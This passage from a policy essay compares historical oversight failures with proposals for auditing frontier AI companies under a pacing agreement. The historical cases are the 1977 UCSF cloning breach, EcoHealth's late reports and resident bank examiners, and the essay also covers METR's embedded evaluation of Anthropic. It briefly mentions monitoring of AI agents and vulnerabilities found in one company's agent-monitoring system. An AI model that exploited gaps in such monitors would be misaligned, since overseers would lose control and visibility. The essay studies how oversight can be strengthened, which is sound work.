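Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. P3 laboratories had to keep their air pressure low so that air flowed in, not out. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. EK2, the middle level, required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to keep the foreign DNA going after an escape. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size might leave ten that could do so. Work with rat genes required P3 and EK2.

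The carrier, or vector, was usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee recommended vectors for approval, and the NIH director then decided whether to certify them. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only two plasmids for experiments with mammalian DNA.

The guidelines did not have the force of law. At first they applied only to research that the NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes, but other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the scientists they funded. Compliance remains a condition of funding. Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* says that compliance is mandatory at any institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research, and that each investigator must make sure the laboratory complies. Later versions of the guidelines let the NIH suspend funds both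 for the offending project and for the institution's other recombinant DNA research, which gives other scientists there a reason to care whether their colleagues comply.

### The rat insulin gene

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene by putting it into bacteria that would copy it. One was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and another was at Harvard under the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert. The winner could expect scientific fame and perhaps a share in a new way of making insulin for diabetics.

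The San Francisco scientists had ready access to pBR322, a plasmid built in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the university. It was easier to use than its predecessors and, its designers thought, less likely to spread from one bacterium to another. The laboratory was an early supplier of plasmids to researchers around the world, according to *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (Betlach, 2002), an oral history by one of its technicians. In mid-January the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 but asked for more safety data before the director certified it.

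According to Cook-Deegan, Boyer telephoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich did not know that approval differed from certification. He told William Rutter, the head of his department, that the plasmid had been approved, and Rutter let him go ahead without checking. The mistake was easy to make because the NIH often announced even its formal certifications by telephone. Its recombinant DNA office admitted that it was "desperately understaffed".

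The laboratory's directors learned of the breach on 1 March. William Gartland, who ran that office, told one of them, Howard Goodman, at a conference in Utah that the NIH had not certified pBR322. But researchers at the bench, including Ullrich, had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February. They made no new clones after that meeting, according to the university's later report, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had. The university's biosafety committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene.

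Rutter then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science, who had chaired the committee that wrote the guidelines. They decided against a formal report. Rutter later testified that the purpose of the call was "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and the group used it to clone the gene again. Cook-Deegan calls pMB9 technically inferior and less safe. On 23 May Rutter and Goodman announced the cloning at a press conference and did not mention the first attempt.

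The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard about the breach through rumour, from a technician in Rutter's laboratory in May. He raised it at a meeting on 3 June, but the committee had too few details to realise there had been a violation. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned Gartland to ask about it. The NIH's deputy director had known for about six months by then.

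Wade's article appeared on 30 September, and Senate hearings followed in November. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action. In October, the Harvard Crimson reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly under such strict rules. They had reason to ask, since the first cloning had taken about six weeks, from mid-January to early March, but the group sent its article to *Science* only three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9. However, a team repeating its own work should be faster, so the timing alone proves little.

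Better evidence emerged in a patent suit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, which a federal judge decided in December 1995. It included laboratory notes and letters that the 1977 investigations had missed. In registered letters of March 1977, Rutter and Goodman had told each other that they were keeping the purified DNA from the forbidden clones. They testified that they had changed their minds and destroyed it, but the judge did not believe them. Three of the four pieces of DNA in the *Science* article began and ended at the same points as pieces in the notes on pBR322, and the fourth matched other data from that work.

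The judge concluded that the published results came at least partly from the uncertified plasmid, and that commercial interests had driven the group to keep using them. Goodman's notes on a call with the biotechnology company Genentech two weeks after the Utah meeting included the words "Lay low. Not approved." The main expert witness, Gilbert, had led the rival group at Harvard and was hardly neutral, but the university's own expert agreed that the fourth match was unlikely to be chance. The judge held the patent unenforceable because the university had misled the patent office. An appeals court reversed that ruling in July 1997 but found the disputed claims invalid for other reasons.

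No one involved seems to have endangered the public. Safety data that arrived in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was among the safest vectors available, and the NIH certified it on 7 July. The harm was to rivals who waited for certification and so risked losing a race to a group that had not. Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s, complaints about how regulation and patenting affected scientific competition were increasingly overshadowing concern about safety. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI pacing, where companies also fear losing ground to rivals.

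### A missing memorandum at Harvard

The second case began soon after Wade's article. Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School, had served on the NIH committee that developed the guidelines, but openly described the dangers as "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used the Freedom of Information Act to search the NIH's files and found no memorandum of agreement for his recombinant DNA experiments. The story spread from the scientific press to the general press and then to a Senate hearing.

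Investigators at Harvard and the NIH concluded that Thomas's laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout. He had many documents on file, and Harvard had failed to forward one agreement to the NIH. Cook-Deegan blames Thomas, Harvard and the NIH for what he calls a bureaucratic tangle.

Thomas had also falsely told Harvard's biosafety committee that the NIH was holding up his grants until the committee approved his laboratory for P3 work. The ventilation was inadequate, and the committee never approved the laboratory. This is a point in favour of local committees, since an eminent scientist who had helped write the rules pressured his colleagues and still failed to win their approval.

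In the terms of the earlier example, the San Francisco case was a missed breach and the Harvard case was a false alarm. Yet the NIH held up Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation, while the San Francisco group received no penalty. The outside search worked at Harvard because its target was a missing document. That search could not have caught the San Francisco breach, which nobody had formally reported.

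### Committees that depend on their subjects

These cases expose two weaknesses in the system. One was that it moved slowly. The advisory committee met four times a year, while the laboratories were competing day to day. Certification of pBR322 came 171 days after its provisional approval, and for most of that time the rule kept scientists from using what turned out to be a safer tool. Scientists will find it harder to respect a rule they believe is out of date, especially when they stand to gain by ignoring it. An up-to-date public list of certified vectors would have prevented the original misunderstanding, but not the decision to carry on after 4 February.

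The other weakness was that each reviewer depended on the one below. The NIH relied on the university's committee, which relied on Rutter and Goodman. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30 percent of breaches. If they all check for themselves and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 2.7 percent of breaches (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the second and third see only what the first passes on, at least 30 percent go undetected, however diligent the other two are.

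Reviewing a powerful colleague is also awkward. Rutter chaired his department, and the inventors were entitled to half the net profits from their patents. Cook-Deegan observes, in discussing gene therapy, that a local committee can struggle with a "local star" who brings in money and prestige. (Before the physician Martin Cline's unauthorised gene therapy experiments of 1980, his university's biosafety committee and human subjects committee had each initially deferred to the other.) Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, told the *Crimson* in 1977 that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended totally on self-regulation by scientists.

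There is little later evidence on the committees, and much of it concerns whether they met and kept records, not whether they made laboratories safer. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked nearly 400 of them for their minutes. Many did not supply usable ones, and some committees had rarely or never met. The group was hostile to much of the research, and a committee could respond poorly to its request yet still do its job well, though one that never met could not have reviewed much.

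The same group, the Sunshine Project, exposed a more serious failure in 2007 by requesting records from Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university had not told the federal authorities as the law required. The government halted the university's work with the most dangerous microbes and toxins, and the university paid a $1 million fine. Those penalties came from the laws on dangerous pathogens, which allow much harsher penalties than the NIH guidelines do.

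Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committees online, and it publishes the committees' membership lists. Outsiders can now spot an inactive committee without writing 400 letters. But minutes can only record what the members heard. Someone reading the minutes of 3 June 1977 would not have learned that anyone in San Francisco had broken the guidelines, because the committee did not know. The broader rules the NIH drafted in August 2026 would presumably also give the committees many more projects to review.

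### The case for local review

Defenders of the system can point out that Cook-Deegan knew of only two violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines, one inadvertent at first and one deliberate, and of no serious accident. Research went ahead, and the rules became looser as evidence of safety accumulated. He sees the main story as the "remarkable success" of guidelines that most scientists respected.

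Scientists had good reasons to obey the rules. Some worried about the hazard, and many feared stricter regulation than the NIH's. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research within a few years, while Fredrickson was trying to keep the reviews flexible and local. A public scandal could have led to a much stricter law. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the San Francisco breach might have done so if it had come out in the spring of 1977, when Congress was considering the bills. Fear of such a law would therefore have encouraged scientists to keep quiet about a breach as well as to obey the rules.

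The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Scientists had overestimated the risks, so even a poor system would probably have had few accidents. The count of violations is also a minimum, because the committee missed the San Francisco breach, which a reporter found. But the defence is right that a central office inspecting every experiment would have needed far more staff than the NIH had, and might have delayed useful research by years. Local committees made the rules workable when most people were willing to follow them, but were much less suited to catching someone who wasn't.

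### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI, and its later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

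1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

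On paper, the Accord is more thorough than the 1976 system, which did not require an outside auditor. But it does not limit what the companies may build or how fast. They could meet every commitment while accelerating, so the Accord could support a slowdown only if it were combined with a definition of the forbidden activity.

The agreement also has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The text allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to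 police the safety of AI tools.

The administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the closest equivalent to the NIH in this arrangement. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment for the fourth layer is softer. Companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external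 auditor*.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against, which is a little odd. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal to each company, whereas the NIH guidelines were public and the same for everyone, which is why the Environmental Defense Fund could tell that a document was missing from a file.

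### Review inside a company

The NIH's main advantage was that it could punish a university without hurting itself, because it could give the money it withheld from one laboratory to another. An AI company gets most of its money from customers and investors, who may well prefer it to move faster. The company also pays its internal safety team, often partly in shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. Members of a university committee also had ties to the people they reviewed, but they usually had grants and reputations of their own to lose if a colleague's breach became public.

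Some of these weaknesses can be fixed even where there is no grant to withdraw. The external auditor should probably be able to examine training records and question staff directly, rather than only assess the internal team's reports, so that its errors depend less on the team's. If the team and the auditor each missed 30 percent of breaches independently, only 9 percent would escape both. The board committee would add less than its title suggests, because under the Accord it learns of problems mainly from the team and the auditor.

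The easiest part of the NIH system to copy would be written approval before the work starts. A company could require its internal team to sign and date a permission for each large training run and each new internal use of a frontier model. A dishonest company could still cheat, but it would have to forge records or leave gaps in them, and an auditor could compare the permissions with the computing logs. The San Francisco scientists were exposed by their own notes after someone finally used a legal power to demand them, whereas an auditor under a voluntary accord would see only what the contract allows.

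A national body could review a company's most valuable models, which a local committee might be reluctant to block. When the NIH's advisory committee took over the review of gene therapy in the 1980s, it could stand up to the leading experts in the field. LeRoy Walters, who chaired its working group on the subject, attributed this partly to open meetings, regular press coverage, rotating membership and experts who were not direct competitors of the people under review. At least two of these conditions would be difficult to meet for AI, because companies will not want to discuss unreleased models in public and many of the people who understand such models best work for a competitor.

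The review would also have to be much faster. If clearing a new model took 171 days, as clearing pBR322 took the NIH, the review would last longer than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. The company under review would be strongly tempted to start early, and its own safety team would probably be the first to know if it did.

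## Reports by the restrained party, and outside auditors

Most agreements rely partly on the restrained party to report on itself. It knows its own work best, and the other parties spend almost nothing to get its reports. It usually must send them regular reports by fixed dates and notify them immediately if a specified event occurs. An outside auditor then compares the reports with records made for other reasons, such as receipts, laboratory notebooks or computing logs. Without such records, the auditor can check only that the reports arrived on time and do not contradict one another.

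### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan experiments

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from animals to people. In 2014 the NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and it passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists made hybrid viruses by giving one bat coronavirus the surface protein of another, and tested them in mice that carried the human receptor such viruses use to enter cells.

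In 2016 the NIH decided that its funding pause did not cover this work, but it attached a condition. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and notify the NIH immediately. EcoHealth had proposed the tenfold threshold itself.

A tenfold increase sounds easy to verify, but the condition did not specify how or when to measure growth. In the disputed experiment, mice infected with a hybrid at first carried more than ten times as much viral genetic material as mice infected with the parent strain. EcoHealth argued that copies of a genome are not the same as live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. In its audit of the case, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) faults the NIH for giving only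 limited guidance on how to comply. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department.)

The evidence was in EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of the grant, which was due in September 2019. The NIH did not follow up on the missing report for nearly two years. When it read the report, it concluded that EcoHealth should have told the agency about the result immediately.

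EcoHealth disputed both charges. It said it had started submitting the report on the NIH's website in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that it had finished the upload then. It also said it had disclosed similar results in its fourth-year report, in April 2018, and that nobody at the NIH had objected. If so, the NIH missed two chances to ask about them. A missing report should be the easiest breach to notice, because noticing it only requires knowing the due date, but the NIH was awarding more than $30 billion in research grants a year, and apparently nobody was checking this one.

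In November 2021 the NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan Institute of Virology's laboratory notebooks and original electronic files. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the request to the institute, which never supplied them. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak. EcoHealth's right to see the records was of little use by then, because the only copies were in another country.

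The auditors could check the spending much more thoroughly than the science. They examined 150 transactions worth about $2.6 million and found $89,171 in costs that the grants should not have covered, including some bonuses, tuition and travel. They did not assess whether the virus had shown enhanced growth, or whether the NIH or EcoHealth had interpreted the results correctly. They also found that the NIH, which was responsible for checking EcoHealth, had broken its own rules when it terminated one of EcoHealth's grants.

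In September 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. Its reasons included the late report, the failure to give immediate notice and the missing notebooks. The January 2025 decision came more than five years after the report was due.

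The notebooks might have shown when the researchers first saw the growth, whether they carried on with the experiment afterwards, and whether live virus had increased as much as the genetic material. Nobody can answer these questions from a summary written for a funder. (They are separate from the question of where COVID-19 came from. The NIH has said that the viruses in the reported experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source.)

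### Radioactive waste at sea

EcoHealth's reports were late and, in the NIH's view, incomplete. In the halt to dumping radioactive waste at sea, one of the seven diplomatic cases that Herzog and Parson studied, a party's reports were false.

In 1983 the members of the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, voted to suspend the dumping of low-level radioactive waste while experts studied the risks. The halt was voluntary, and in 1985 the members extended it indefinitely. Governments reported their own dumping, and the International Atomic Energy Agency compiled a worldwide inventory from their reports.

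In 1989 the Soviet Union said that it had never dumped radioactive waste at sea, was not doing so and had no plans to. In 1993 a Russian government commission led by Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, disclosed that the country had routinely dumped such waste in Arctic and Pacific waters since 1959. Some of it, including submarine reactors that still contained fuel, was far too radioactive to count as low-level.

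The inventory had made the honest countries look worst. Britain, which had declared its dumping, had a long entry, while the Soviet Union had none. A new government with little reason to protect the old one's reputation eventually exposed the false report, which the monitoring arrangements had failed to do. If an AI slowdown relied on similar confessions, a violation might stay hidden until a company changed its leadership or a country changed its regime.

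Somebody can notice a missing report, but a false report of no activity looks just like a true one. To tell them apart, a checker needs evidence other than what the restrained party prepared for the check.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

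On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they assess. Employee-like access goes much further than the outside audit that the White House Accord requires.

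EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the METR team at six people. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives more of the terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

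Under these terms, an evaluator in the building could notice a training run that no report mentions. EcoHealth's funder, on the other side of the world, could not have noticed unreported work in this way. But the arrangement is voluntary, and an evaluator who learns of a breach has no power to stop it. Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law.

### What happened with resident bank examiners

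Both Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to bank supervision. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, station examiners at the largest US banks. Unlike METR, these examiners have legal authority to demand a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to change its behaviour.

The usual worry is that examiners who spend years among bankers come to see things the bankers' way. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff and described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Some staff told him that the banks had captured their supervisors.

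Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, made a similar complaint a few years later. She said superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and then dismissed her in 2012. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and the recordings became public in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for this reason, and a court rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

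These accounts show that deference happens, but not how common it is or whether it gets worse with time on site. A 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues offers better evidence on leniency. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors were about twice as likely to lower a rating. The researchers attribute part of the difference to state regulators' concern for the local economy. The study showed that two examiners with much the same access can reach different verdicts because of whom they work for, but it did not test the effect of time on site.

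There is also good evidence that removing examiners does harm. When a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, it lost many staff and did far fewer examinations. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the lenders it supervised then took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere and were more likely to fail. On this evidence, a somewhat friendly examiner is probably better than none.

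Auditors can miss problems even when they work on site. The Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank's regular reports had shown the trading unit exceeding its risk limits for months, but the examiners did not follow up. The NIH made much the same mistake with EcoHealth's reports. METR has six people at Anthropic, so it will need to choose carefully what to look at.

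The usual defences are to move lead examiners to another bank every few years and to restrict the jobs they can take afterwards. Since 2005, American law has made senior examiners wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they supervised. AI evaluators will probably need a similar rule, because the companies they assess are among the most likely to hire people with their skills.

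### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is the best test so far of deep access to an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

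METR said the data also included measurements from pretraining and later stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

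Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

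This information is useful, and nobody outside Anthropic could have obtained it, because some of the data points are models the company never released. But it would be a weak basis for enforcing a speed limit. If companies had agreed not to exceed 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic over the limit, but its range would also include rates that complied. An accused company could choose the analysis that gave 1.1, and that defense would be hard to refute.

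METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait for chips to run them.

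METR also obtained the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, a much simpler fact and one of the more useful ones. An evaluator who has that date and the date researchers first used the model to develop its successor can check a waiting period without estimating the speed of progress.

### The redacted evidence

The limits of this method are clearest in what METR could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered.

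The assessment had started two months before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators, and this right was broader than the categories in the October terms. But the new terms may not produce a much fuller report, because Anthropic's October announcement gave compute and training information as examples of what it could not share publicly. A pacing agreement would need evidence about both.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down, since publishing methods for faster research would speed it up. It also makes a company least willing to show the evidence to its rivals, who most need convincing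 that it is keeping its word.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) bases a worrying forecast on the finding that AI was probably the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted version, so she took the finding on trust. She notes that the reasons for it had been redacted, so readers who trust METR less cannot check it.

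A cancelled check may have been a more serious restriction than redaction. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. But a slowdown that limits capabilities research and allows safety research would depend on this measurement, and a company in breach would have a strong reason to cancel it.

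METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, whereas bank examiners can return to a bank even after annoying it.

### The August risk report

METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic reported publicly in its August 2026 risk report that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested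 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, since the company's own estimate was below two, but it left out the uncertainty where it mattered most. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company was below that threshold, when the private version would have left them unsure.

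METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, more than two months after the report. That week, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

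METR had disagreed with the company before. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic has evidently not captured METR yet, since METR has repeatedly criticised it in public. But METR depended on Anthropic to show it the material it criticised. After its first such review, in 2025, METR said its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them.

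### What an auditor must be free to see, copy and publish

The auditor, rather than the company, has to choose what to examine. Suppose a company carried out 400 training runs in a year and 4 of them broke the agreement. An auditor who picks 40 runs at random has about a 34 percent chance of including at least one of the 4, and would have to examine about 175 to raise that chance to 90 percent. If the company picks the 40, the chance may be zero, because it can leave out all 4. For the same reason, the company should not be able to cancel a check once the parties have agreed on it.

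Random selection works only if the list of runs is complete, so the auditor also needs the raw computing logs and the bills from cloud providers. The auditor's right of access has to cover subsidiaries, contractors and partners abroad, all of whom should have to accept it before they receive any money or chips. EcoHealth's auditors recommended that EcoHealth secure access to all its partners' records, but by then the Wuhan institute had stopped cooperating.

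Evaluators also need to test unreleased models themselves and speak to staff without a manager present. Staff will be careful what they say if they fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that partly concerned communication with METR, which gives staff reason to worry.

The right to copy records is less obvious, but the missing notebooks are a strong reason to grant it. An auditor who can only read documents on a company laptop loses the evidence when the company takes the laptop back. Companies can reasonably object that copies might leak. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

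As a compromise, the company could leave sealed copies of its logs with a third party that both sides trust, to be opened only in a dispute. It could also give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone later altered it. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents. The auditor could use it to prove that a log had been rewritten, but not that the original was accurate.

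The company should have no power over the published verdict. An auditor must be able to say whether the company kept its commitment, how confident the auditor is, which checks it could not complete, and whether the missing evidence might change its answer. Most readers could do without the technical details if a body with the expertise to judge them saw the full version. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions, suggests that Congress should obtain the unredacted assessment, by subpoena if necessary. A government agency or a panel of evaluators from other organisations could also review it and rule on disputed redactions.

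Rival companies might find an auditor's verdict easier to believe if the same auditor inspected all of them, since each would know from experience how thorough the auditor was. METR already has some contact with both leading companies. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this. An auditor's terms should therefore include the right to return and check.

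The other parties also need the verdict in time to act on it. METR published its acceleration assessment a week after finishing eleven weeks of work, which is quick compared with the EcoHealth case but slow if rivals are only a few months apart. An evaluator permanently on site could report simple facts, such as the start of a training run during a waiting period, within a day or so. The agreement would have to let the evaluator tell the other parties without first sending the finding to the company for redaction.

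## What colleagues, insiders and journalists find out

Even without an audit, the people who do the work know about it, and their colleagues, rivals and friends often do too. Informal detection depends on one of them telling somebody who can act. During the first pause on recombinant DNA research, this was the only way to catch a breach.

### A pause without a monitor

In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists "not to initiate" two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Nobody had to report anything or check that others complied. The pause lasted seven months, until the Asilomar meeting ended in February 1975.

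Several sources say that researchers universally observed the pause, but the claim rests mostly on the recollection of Berg and Singer, who had both helped to organise Asilomar. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had also chaired the committee that asked for the pause. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) made the claim two decades later and gave no evidence for it. Herzog and Parson took their statement from that paper, and Grace (2015) cites the same sentence in *The Asilomar Conference*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also uses the phrase "universally observed".

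There are better reasons to think that most scientists complied. For almost a year, the only suitable carrier for foreign DNA was a plasmid called pSC101, from Stanley Cohen's laboratory at Stanford. *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974), a memo evidently by Cohen, says that he sent the plasmid only to scientists who accepted his conditions. They could not use it to put DNA from tumour viruses or human disease viruses into bacteria, or to create new combinations of antibiotic resistance, and they could not pass it on. He knew of no violation, although he admitted his "obvious lack of ability to enforce compliance". Cohen was not neutral, because he was arguing that scientists did not need outside regulation. He also mentioned a very few scientists who may have been prepared to do hazardous experiments.

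Stanley Cohen's control of the plasmid was weakening even during the pause. In *DNA cloning* (2013), he recalls that almost any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could use the method. In November 1974 another Stanford group reported a different carrier, made from a virus that infects bacteria.

The field was small enough for news to travel. Fredrickson reports that Berg invited about 90 Americans to Asilomar and about 60 scientists from 12 other countries. Many of them worked in the same laboratories or on neighbouring problems, so probably only dozens of laboratories could do the forbidden experiments. The scientists met at small conferences every few months and asked one another for materials, and a supplier who asked what the materials were for could learn a good deal about other people's plans. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists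 seemed to call Berg constantly in 1973 to ask for his materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment".

Even so, Berg missed an experiment by a student from his own laboratory. That summer John Morrow worked with Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog genes in bacteria. Morrow did much of the work on Berg's campus, and Distillations says he did it without Berg's knowledge. The experiment broke no rule.

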